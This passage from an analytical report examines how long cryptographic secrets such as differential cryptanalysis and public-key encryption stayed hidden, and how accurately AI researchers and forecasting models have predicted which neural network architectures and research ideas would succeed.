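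Coppersmith has an interest in defending his own cipher, but Biham and Shamir's results support him. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), they found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. They could break a version with half the usual number of rounds in two minutes on a personal computer. By Coppersmith's calculation, using their attack on the full cipher would require choosing more than a thousand trillion bytes of text and having the target machine encrypt them all.

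The secrecy did harm outside the agencies. Many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES, when the secret was actually a strength. Civilian designers didn't know what they had to defend against. NTT described FEAL as better than DES in several respects, but den Boer broke the early version by having it encrypt 100 to 10,000 chosen messages. Nobody outside the agencies can compare this harm with the benefits, because the NSA hasn't revealed which foreign ciphers the attack helped it read.

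The IBM team didn't foresee linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that Mitsuru Matsui found in the early 1990s. It needs less text and doesn't require the attacker to choose it. Coppersmith concedes that a stricter design rule would have made DES more resistant to this attack, and that as far as he remembers the team didn't use that rule. It isn't clear whether the NSA knew more. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether theirs was the strongest attack his team had known about, he refused to answer.

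The agencies seem to have judged ideas by how useful they were for existing work. Differential cryptanalysis helped them break ciphers and design better ones, so its value was obvious to them. Many of those who would benefit most from public-key cryptography were shoppers, banks and software companies, but GCHQ worked mainly for the government.

### How long the secrets lasted

| Discovery | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Gap |
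|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 (Ellis) | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6.4 years |
| The RSA method | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3.4 years |
| Public-key methods that rely on the difficulty of logarithms | January 1974 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 2.8 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier (IBM) | 1990 (Murphy; Biham and Shamir) | About 16 years |

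Some of these dates depend on what counts as the discovery. Williamson's January 1974 report covered his more complicated scheme. He wrote up the version that matches Diffie and Hellman's in the same month that they found theirs, so dating his discovery by that write-up would leave no gap, although he had thought of it much earlier.

The table shows that secrets in cryptography have lasted from about three years to sixteen, but it can't give a typical figure. It includes only discoveries that an agency or company kept secret, an outsider rediscovered and the original owner later admitted to. Adding secrets that nobody has rediscovered would raise the average. Adding ideas that outsiders found first would lower it. For example, Ellis says that nobody in the closed community anticipated the knapsack ciphers.

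The rows aren't independent either, because three of them concern public-key encryption, and RSA's inventors started from Diffie and Hellman's work. That leaves two separate cases, one in which the secret lasted about six years and one in which it lasted about sixteen. Two cases are too few to tell whether a typical secret lasts 3 years or 30.

The number of people searching also affects how long a discovery stays secret. Very few academics worked on cryptography in 1970, and many more did by 1990, yet the differential attack stayed hidden longer than public-key encryption. This is possibly because Diffie and Hellman were working on a problem anyone could see, while there were few outward signs that there was a differential attack to find. AI is different again because many rich companies are now racing to build it.

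### Asking academics to send in their papers

The NSA considered Diffie and Hellman's technique classified, although it accepted that they had found it without seeing any secret material. It then had to decide what to do about academics who might find more such techniques.

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing work on cryptography might break weapons export laws. The society was about to hold a conference at which Hellman's group would present new results, including the knapsack cipher. Stanford University's lawyer advised that its students shouldn't speak, so Hellman presented their papers. Nobody prosecuted him. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional.

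Because compulsion looked doubtful, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, tried persuasion. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in 1980. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary pre-publication review. Authors would send their papers to the NSA, which could ask them to change or hold back a paper, but the authors could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on his patent application for a cipher device, then lifted it after protests.

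Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA for review, and it asked for changes to only a few. Others did not take part, and the scheme faded away without controlling the field. The review could not cover researchers abroad, such as Biham and Shamir, who did their public work on the differential attack at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Reviewers also faced the problem that IBM and the NSA had with DES, because asking an author to cut a particular paragraph reveals that it matters.

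A 1989 case shows how weak informal pressure could be. Ralph Merkle, an inventor of the knapsack cipher, had described new ciphers in a paper, and Xerox consulted the NSA about it. The agency asked the company not to publish, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. Biham and Shamir later applied their method to shortened versions of one of the ciphers, Khafre. Publication had helped expose the design's limits, which potential users would have wanted to know.

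In hindsight the NSA's fears look exaggerated. Bomgardner writes that the agency kept doing its job well, and that Diffie and other academics often helped it. He was writing for the NSA, though, and the records needed to check his claim are mostly secret. Kibler seems to have been right that the agency's technical lead would shrink, but the harm was apparently smaller than he feared.

### The numbers nobody could explain

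The NSA's silence about a later standard caused suspicion for more than twenty years. In 2000 the US government published a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects that underlie the newer family of public-key codes. Many websites use these curves to prove their identity. Part of each curve's definition came from putting a long number, called a seed, through a scrambling function. The NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from.

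The scrambling was meant to show that nobody had chosen the curves to be weak. But if the NSA knew a secret weakness that affected a small share of curves, it could have tried seed after seed until it got a weak one. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) recounts a similar suspicion from the early 1990s, when RSA's supporters accused the NSA of hiding a back door, meaning a secret way in, in a rival standard. The suspicion about the curves became more reasonable when it emerged that the NSA had put a back door in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*).

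Most specialists still trusted the curves. Koblitz and Menezes thought it implausible that the NSA had known in the 1990s of a weakness that public researchers still hadn't found. But nobody could settle the matter, because the agency's people had forgotten the details. Jerry Solinas, who generated the seeds in 1997, remembered scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him recalling that a colleague, Bob Reiter, had written the code and didn't remember the details either.

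Solinas died in early 2023. That October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who found the original phrases, and triple that if the winner gave the money to charity. People treated the search as a password-cracking challenge and tried to guess the joke.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's Claude model without mentioning the joke. The model solved it in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number function on Unix computers, which someone had started with the current time, and not from a phrase. The seed for the most widely used curve dates from 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, Greenwich time. Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds, as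 he explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026).

Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and a modern computer could try each as a starting time fairly quickly. Human searchers could probably have found the answer years earlier if they hadn't trusted the memory of the person who was there. Claude may have succeeded because nobody had told it the story, but it may instead have come across the joke in its training data, or tested many ordinary explanations faster than a person would.

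The answer makes a back door in the curves very unlikely. The best-known scenario for one required the NSA to choose freely among about 2⁷⁰ seeds (a thousand billion billion). Valsorda calculates that even if the agency could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it, it would have had only about 2³⁰ (a billion) to choose from. He allowed for 16 because the procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the agency used, and neither he nor the Anthropic team has found a convincing reason why it skipped the rest.

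The NSA could have prevented most of the suspicion in 2000 by publishing the few lines of code that made the seeds. Doing so would have given an enemy nothing useful. Valsorda now recommends these curves over their main rival, though he notes that the answer came "just in time for them to be retired" in favour of post-quantum codes.

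## How well have researchers predicted which AI architectures would succeed?

For most of their field's history, AI researchers let others check their forecasts, which agencies that keep their inventions secret seldom do. They argued about neural networks in print, published what they built and occasionally bet a dinner on the outcome.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort inputs into categories. Newspapers reported that the US Navy, which was funding the work, expected later versions to walk, talk and become conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed in their book *Perceptrons* that a network with one layer of adjustable connections can't learn some very simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Adding layers might have solved the problem, but Minsky and Papert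 wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They invited others to test this hunch, but few did for over a decade. Money and students moved to other kinds of AI, although historians disagree about how much the book contributed.

*Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, correctly proved that single-layer neural networks had basic limits, but wrongly suggested that extending them to several layers would be fruitless. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with several layers could learn well through backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. Interest in neural networks revived, then faded again in the 1990s, when a rival method called the support vector machine did as well on the data of the time and had a clearer theory.

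In March 1995 two researchers at Bell Labs made written bets about neural networks, and each lost his bet. Larry Jackel bet that by 2000 people would be able to explain quantitatively why large neural networks work. Vladimir Vapnik, an inventor of the support vector machine, bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would use networks essentially like those of 1995.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Its design was based on networks that Yann LeCun had built at Bell Labs around 1989. The team had improved that design, but they also had more than a million labelled photographs and fast graphics chips. The sceptics of the 1990s had judged neural networks fairly on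 the small datasets they had, but they missed an advantage that appeared only with far more data and computing power.

### Reviewers as forecasters

Reviewers at academic conferences make predictions of this kind every year, since they have to pick the papers that other researchers will need, and they have rejected some very influential ones. In 1995 the conference now called NeurIPS rejected a paper on long short-term memory (LSTM), the design that dominated language processing just before the transformer. In 2012 it rejected a paper on dropout, a training technique that Krizhevsky's winning network used. In 2014 it rejected a paper on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one and which AI companies now use routinely.

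These famous rejections can't show how often reviewers are wrong. As a better test, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. The conference accepted a little under a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed about roughly 35 per cent, which means the reviewers did only a little better than chance.

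Cortes and Lawrence followed the papers for seven years. Their *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers. Among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere, higher scores did correlate with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

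The accepted papers had fairly similar scores, which makes any correlation harder to find, and fashionable topics attract citations as well as useful ones. But a laboratory deciding what to keep secret is in much the same position as those reviewers, because it has already thrown out the ideas that obviously failed and has to guess which of the decent ones will matter.

### What people expected of the transformer

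In June 2017 eight researchers at Google described the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and has to fit what it remembers into a memory of fixed size. A transformer instead uses attention, which compares each word directly with the others. Chips can make these comparisons in parallel, so training is faster. The transformer beat the best published systems at translating English into German, and its largest version took three and a half days to train on eight chips.

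The transformer's inventors planned to try it on images, audio and video, so they expected it to do more than translate. Other specialists were slower to see this. Sasha Rush, a translation researcher who wrote a popular line-by-line guide to the paper, says in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022) that the transformer was obviously useful for translation, but that he couldn't have foreseen its importance to the rest of machine learning. Researchers had good reason to be cautious about new designs. In July 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom reported that a carefully tuned ordinary LSTM beat several newer architectures.

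Google researchers invented the Transformer, but the company misjudged what people would do with it. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight inventors, predicted before ChatGPT appeared that chatbots might replace web search and create trillions of dollars in value, according to 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). Google declined to release its chatbot, Meena, and Shazeer left in 2021. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back. He left again in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI.

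In *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 interview published by Patel, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said that Google had judged chatbots as it judged its search engine, by whether the answers were correct, and they often weren't. He said the company hadn't appreciated how much people would value help with things they would never ask a search engine, such as writing a note to a vet.

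Patel also asked whether Google should have kept the transformer to itself. Shazeer replied that the company probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, often by watching what others did with it, and that the market was growing for everyone. The transformer is therefore only a partial failure of prediction, since its inventors thought it was important. Google's researchers published as a matter of course, and nothing public shows that anyone there weighed publication against keeping a lead.

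### Replacements that didn't last

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, because doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The essayist Gwern keeps a bibliography of proposed ways to reduce this. Some mostly use local attention, which takes less computation, and add a little global attention. Others remove parts of the network, or leave parts random instead of training them.

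Few of these ideas caught on. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many proposed changes to the transformer under the same conditions and reported in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* that most made no meaningful difference. Inventors tend to spend more time tuning their own design than the one it has to beat, which can produce a gain that disappears when someone else runs the comparison. Melis and his colleagues had found the same problem with the LSTM's rivals.

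The best-known recent challenger to the transformer is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023. It reads text in sequence and keeps a memory of fixed size, as an LSTM does, but trains much faster. Reviewers for ICLR, another leading conference, rejected the paper in 2024. Mamba has not replaced the transformer, but several companies now combine layers of this kind with attention, so the reviewers were wrong if they doubted that the idea would matter.

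### Why small experiments mislead

Researchers choose between architectures mostly by testing small versions. But when Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten designs in 2022, they found that the best one at one scale wasn't always the best at another.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an improvement compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm with modest computing power but brings large benefits with more. The transformer is the most important example. To measure its advantage, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs of various sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared how much computing power each design needed to reach the same target for predicting text.

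| Comparison | Computing power an LSTM needed, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Easier target | 7.9 times |
| Harder target | 29 times |
| At the computing levels of 2017 | About 77 times |

Someone who tested only the smallest models would have correctly concluded that the transformer was better, but would have greatly underestimated how much better.

Most of the other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested were changes to details such as normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. Each saved less than half the computing power, and the saving stayed about the same at every model size they tried. The gains also overlapped. In a small model, multiplying the separate gains from all the changes since the LSTM gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. A laboratory that keeps ten tricks secret may therefore have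 a much smaller lead than it would estimate by measuring each one separately.

Small experiments also misled researchers about how to scale up models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI worked out how to divide extra computing power between a bigger model and more training text. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the computing power would train a model about 29 times larger on about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 10 times each in this case. Their model Chinchilla beat an earlier DeepMind model that was four times larger and had used about the same computing power. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models, because the two rules give similar results at that size.

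The research cited earlier, which estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, put the total saving at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than 100-fold at small scale, or one halving every 20 months or slower. At the scale of 2023 they can account for 3,360-fold, and 88 per cent of that, measured logarithmically, comes from the transformer and the corrected rule for scaling. How long a method stays useful may therefore depend on how many chips its owner and rivals have.

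Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, so they extrapolated their figures for 2023 from small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their main finding but offers another explanation. Laboratories were buying more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that would make good use of it. If the supply of chips had stopped growing, they might have found more methods that help small models. If this explanation is right, the pattern reflects what researchers were looking for, and it could change.

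Dean and Shazeer told Patel that Google's researchers try many ideas on small models, test the promising ones at medium and then larger scale, and add those that still work to the recipe for the next model. Dean would like to test 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale. Shazeer joked that an idea a brilliant researcher is sure will work has a 2 per cent chance of working. Google does only one training run at the largest scale, so it has no other run to compare it with and puts clever people in a room to work out why it is or isn't going well.

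Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites this interview as evidence that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. That is slightly stronger than what Dean said, since he implied that larger tests eliminate some ideas but did not say how many. Scher also cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments using fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, so small experiments evidently find many good ideas. Researchers who start with small models can use larger tests to reject ideas that worked only at small scale, but they may miss ideas that help only at large scale, because those may never get past the first test.

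### Two companies, two conclusions

The Chinese company MiniMax reported that small tests misled it about linear attention. Linear attention replaces the comparisons between words with a running summary of fixed size, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The company built a hybrid that mixed layers of linear and ordinary "full" attention. Sun reports in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrids matched full attention on the standard tests, but at larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at problems that need several steps of reasoning.

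MiniMax's engineers designed a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But they couldn't tell whether it had other weaknesses, or whether the test would predict performance at even larger scale. For their M2 model, released in October 2025, they went back to full attention. They had also tried another way to reduce computation, a sliding window that limits each word's attention to its recent neighbours, but it did badly on long texts. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the score on one long-text test fell from 90 to 72.

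Within days, people online announced that efficient attention was dead. tscholak (2025), whose team was betting on hybrids, correctly replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax hadn't said that. Sun had written that efficient attention's advantages would emerge as texts got longer and growth in computing power slowed, and that MiniMax was still working on it. A later MiniMax model, M3, uses sparse attention, which makes only some of the comparisons that full attention makes.

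In the same week as tscholak's reply, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, published its own linear attention method. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which uses that method. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest model so far whose weights anyone can download. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 have three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Kimi (2026) estimates that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. That figure covers all the changes to the model, so it is unclear how much linear attention contributed.

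Two capable companies with similar resources looked at similar evidence in the same month and reached opposite decisions. Both may have been right about their own versions, since the details of a linear layer, the training data and the software all affect the result. Sun warned that an experiment on last month's data might produce the opposite result today.

Existing hardware also favours the established design. Zhang and colleagues ran a small Qwen3.5 model on a low-power Huawei chip. A linear-attention layer needed 8.7 times fewer arithmetic operations than a full-attention layer but took three times as long, because the chip spent most of its time moving data. When they reorganised the calculation to suit the chip, without changing the method, the linear attention operations ran up to 36 times faster. Anyone who had tested linear attention on that chip a year earlier would have mistaken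 a software problem for a weakness of the method.

### Predictions that came true

The most successful forecast in modern AI was that neural networks would keep improving as they grew. Kaplan's team found in 2020 that a language model's errors fall along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power increase. OpenAI relied on this finding when it trained GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. The trend continued, even though Kaplan's team was wrong about how to divide computing power between model size and training data.

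OpenAI later made the forecasts more precise. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how researchers used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict its average error at guessing text. They could also predict its score on some programming problems, though other abilities remained hard to forecast.

Small experiments worked well here because OpenAI kept the method the same and changed only the size. Researchers can extrapolate one design's performance curve quite reliably. Comparing two designs is harder, because their curves may cross beyond the tested range. The bet on scaling also didn't depend on picking the winning architecture. Someone who bet on scaling but expected LSTMs to last would still have been right that bigger models would be better.

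People who predicted that the transformer would remain the leading architecture also did well. In July 2020, Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) asked forecasters about December 2025, and the crowd's estimate reached 94 per cent. Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer* asked traders whether a method without attention would take over by the end of 2024, and the answer was no. But betting on the leading architecture would have failed in 2016, when it was the LSTM.

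### The wager between Frankle and Rush

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, and Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, bet publicly on whether transformers would stay dominant. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027. Otherwise Rush wins.

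Rush told Potts in October 2022 that he expected to lose the bet. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies avoid risky changes. Chip designers build for the transformer because it is so widely used, which makes it harder to replace. Rush took the bet partly because he wanted to believe that someone like Gu, working in a university laboratory on a small budget, could invent something radically new. He was interested in S4, a design of Gu's that led to Mamba.

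The terms don't define "Transformer-like", which matters more now than it did in 2022.

| Design | Does it count as transformer-like? |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Yes, if the experts are transformers, according to a Manifold trader who asked Rush |
| Diffusion model, which refines a whole output in steps, with transformer layers | Rush wasn't sure in 2022 and said he would have to ask Frankle |
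| Looped transformer, such as OpenAI's Astra is reported to be | Almost certainly, since it repeats ordinary transformer layers |
| Three linear layers for each full-attention layer, as in Kimi K3 | No public ruling |
| Linear layers with sliding-window attention and no full attention | No public ruling, and the hardest to call a transformer |

The last two rows show the main ways recent leading models use linear attention, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026). Linear attention began as a form of the transformer's own attention that needs less computation, which is an argument for counting hybrids as transformers. But a linear layer works through the text in order and updates a fixed-size memory, and Rush had described S4 as close in spirit to networks that do this. Other designs are easier to classify, such as DeepSeek-V4.1, which keeps attention but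 compresses it and makes fewer comparisons. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several variations of this approach.

With less than four weeks to go, Frankle will very probably win his bet against Rush. Even if hybrids don't count as transformers, Kimi K3 isn't the state of the art, because its makers admit that it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Those two models have since had successors, and reports about Astra suggest that OpenAI's newest design is still a transformer. Most forecasters agree that Frankle will win. On a similar question, Metaculus users put the chance at 98 per cent, though Manifold's traders at one point gave Frankle only 64 per cent. One trader stopped betting on Rush because he expected researchers to concentrate on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) rather than on new architectures.

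A win for Frankle wouldn't show much skill at forecasting, because Laplace's rule, which the report used earlier for ciphers, gives a design that has led for five years about a 60 per cent chance of leading for another four. Rush also deserves some credit, which a yes-or-no bet can't reflect, because layers that carry a fixed-size memory through the text now make up three-quarters of the attention layers in some of the best open models.

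### Will scaling produce general AI?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. About 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

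Nobody can score this prediction properly, because the question gave no deadline and researchers don't agree on what general intelligence is or how to test for it. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, since it could mean transformers trained on ever more text or any neural network that learns from large amounts of data. Dean told Patel that better algorithms, architectures and data contributed at least as much as larger scale to the improvements between generations of Google's models.

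AI's abilities have grown very quickly since the survey. Models descended from the approaches of 2025 have proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, so anyone who expected these approaches to stop improving soon was wrong. The respondents didn't necessarily expect that. The survey asked them about general intelligence, and these proofs don't settle that question.

Some of the people who built the current systems now share part of the majority's view. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, used to believe that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that he now thinks it hasn't led to general AI, and that he and a former Google researcher are looking for a new architecture. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who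 now runs a rival company, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects research to lead again from 2026. Both men have companies or careers that depend on there being something new to find. They also know what the leading laboratories had tried by the time they left, which most of the AAAI's respondents didn't know.

If general AI arrives through a looped transformer with linear layers and a new kind of training, both sides will be able to say they were right, the optimists because of the transformer and the computing power, and the sceptics because of the changes to the architecture and training.

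### Scoring predictions about secret designs

Frankle and Rush made their bet when leading laboratories still described most of their models in detail. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published five months after Rush's interview, called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style model" but withheld its size and the rest of its architecture, citing competition and safety. Shazeer told Patel that Google now publishes "a little less", and Dean said Google might not publish the techniques it considers most critical.

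Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* listed 102 designs by September 2026. They include models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot and open models from OpenAI and Google, but none of the closed GPT, Claude or Gemini models that lead the field. The wager is about the state of the art, so its outcome depends on the designs that outsiders know least about. A company that had replaced the transformer would have a strong commercial reason to keep that secret, and the bet might then be wrongly settled in Frankle's favor.

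Secrecy hides failures even more thoroughly. MiniMax explained why it dropped its hybrid, and Google published Narang's disappointing comparisons, but most companies have no reason to tell rivals which expensive ideas to avoid. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often a laboratory's predictions were right, and the laboratory itself can find out only if it recorded them before seeing the results.

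## How accurate are AI experts when their predictions are tested?

Asking AI researchers to predict the hidden results of many ideas, then counting their correct answers, is a fairer test than looking at famous bets and rejected papers. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave human experts and language models such a test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, and the experts did no better than chance.

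### Forty-five pairs of ideas

Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from papers at leading AI conferences. One pair consists of two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. Both ideas in a pair appear in the same paper's results, because papers use different settings and their numbers may not be comparable. The forecaster reads a description of each idea, without the results, and predicts which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. Sixteen students checked the pairs against the original papers and earned a bonus for catching one another's mistakes. In the last round they found errors in 2.5 per cent of the pairs they checked, down from 11 per cent, and 1,585 pairs remained for testing.

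To compare with people, the researchers picked 45 pairs about language models, covering five topics that included reasoning and efficiency. They recruited 25 experts, five for each topic. About two-thirds had published papers on their topic, and the rest had read about it extensively. Each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair, chose a winner and gave a reason.

The majority of the five experts picked the right idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent. Wen and colleagues also built a forecasting system from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained the model further on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and added a program that finds and summarises relevant earlier papers. This system got 29 of the same 45 pairs right, or 64.4 per cent. It scored 77 per cent on all 1,585 pairs, but no expert tried the full set. The 45 pairs were probably harder than average, since Wen and colleagues call them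 challenging and the system scored lower on them than on the full set.

### Were the experts really guessing?

With only 45 pairs, luck can change the scores a lot. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a score of 22 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 35 to 63 per cent, and a score of 29 with about 50 to 77 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the experts may be right nearly six times in ten, and the system may be no more accurate than they are.

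The system and the experts answered the same questions, so one could be more accurate than the other even though their ranges overlap. A sharper comparison uses only the pairs that one got right and the other got wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, the system alone would have been right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. Two equally good forecasters would produce a gap that wide about one time in five, so this is only weak evidence that the system is better.

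Wen and colleagues also report a higher figure for people, 60.0 per cent, which they treat as a ceiling on human performance. It comes from taking the expert with the highest score in each topic, and they chose these experts after seeing the scores. The figure is no sign of skill, because guessing would produce a higher one. Each topic had about nine pairs, and if five people tossed coins to answer nine questions, the highest scorer would get about 69 per cent right on average.

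It is lower than 69 per cent perhaps because the experts thought alike, which would have made their scores less spread out than those of five coin-tossers. On average, 75.1 per cent of the experts' answers matched the majority view of their group. Wen and colleagues point out that this is about how often reviewers agreed at a major conference in 2021. It sounds like solid agreement, but each expert's own vote helps to make the majority. Five coin-tossers would split 3–2 in 20 of the 32 possible outcomes, 4–1 in 10 of them and 5–0 in the other 2. The average share in the majority is

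(20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 + 2 × 1) / 32 = 68.75 per cent.

The experts scored only a little above this, although over 45 pairs the difference is larger than luck would usually produce. They seem to have shared some intuitions that didn't help them choose. One may have been a taste for mathematics, because they often chose the more mathematical idea when it was the worse one.

The scoring was stricter for the models than for the experts. Wen and colleagues asked each model every question twice, reversing the order of the two ideas the second time, and counted the answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25 per cent. Models without fine-tuning scored about 52 per cent or slightly more. The researchers call this no better than random guessing, but under this rule it probably reflects some skill. The experts answered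 each question only once, so the rule makes the fine-tuned system's lead over them look smaller than it was.

| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct | What guessing would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% | 50% |
| Best expert in each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% | About 69% |
| Fine-tuned system | 45 | 64.4% | 25% to 50%, depending on how consistent the guesses are |
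| Fine-tuned system | 1,585 | 77% | The same |
| Fine-tuned system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | The same |

The choice of ideas probably made the test harder for everyone. Researchers rarely publish an idea that didn't work at all, so the pairs leave out most of the bad ones. The conference reviewers whose scores Cortes and Lawrence studied were good at spotting poor papers but bad at ranking decent ones. The same may be true of Wen's experts. If so, they would do better on the unsorted ideas that a laboratory starts with. That wouldn't help much with secrecy, because a laboratory doesn't have to decide whether to withhold a method until it has discarded the obvious failures.

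Testing on published results may also have made the task easier for the fine-tuned system. Authors usually report that their own new method beats older ones, so a model could score well by learning to pick the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea won. They then used a language model to propose hundreds of other superficial clues, such as how specialised an idea sounds, and tested the 289 that they could. On average, the system was right 81 per cent of the time when the clue pointed to the winner and 69 per cent when it pointed to the loser. The system therefore partly relies on such clues, although some of them may be good reasons to prefer an idea.

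The last row of the table is the closest to the problem a laboratory faces. The 33 ideas were unpublished and came from an earlier study in which researchers spent about 103 hours building and testing each one. The system had to predict whether each idea beat the method it was meant to improve on. It was right on 21 of the 33, which is consistent with a true accuracy of 47 to 78 per cent.

### Learning from old leaderboards

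In May 2026, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan of the Indian company TCS published *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, for which they trained much smaller models on a similar task. They took their pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, picked the winner in 77.1 per cent of 869 test pairs. GPT-5, a far larger model with no special training for the task, managed 61.1 per cent. Mule and colleagues also asked every question in both orders and required both answers to be right, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

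The small model's advantage disappeared on subjects outside its training. The researchers had trained it on language leaderboards, and on leaderboards for other subjects, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, its score fell to 46 per cent, the same as GPT-5's. The best of their other versions reached 49 per cent. On Wen's test set, their best score was 67.5 per cent, which is good for a model that had not been trained on pairs of that kind but below the 77 per cent of Wen's own system.

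Much of the original score may therefore have come from knowing one field's history. A leaderboard compares methods from different years, and newer methods tend to be stronger. The written justifications from one of the trained models often cited an idea being more recent, even though the descriptions included no dates.

A laboratory could still use a model like this to sort routine improvements, for which many comparable results exist. The model would be least reliable on methods unlike anything in its training data, and those methods are more likely to be worth keeping secret.

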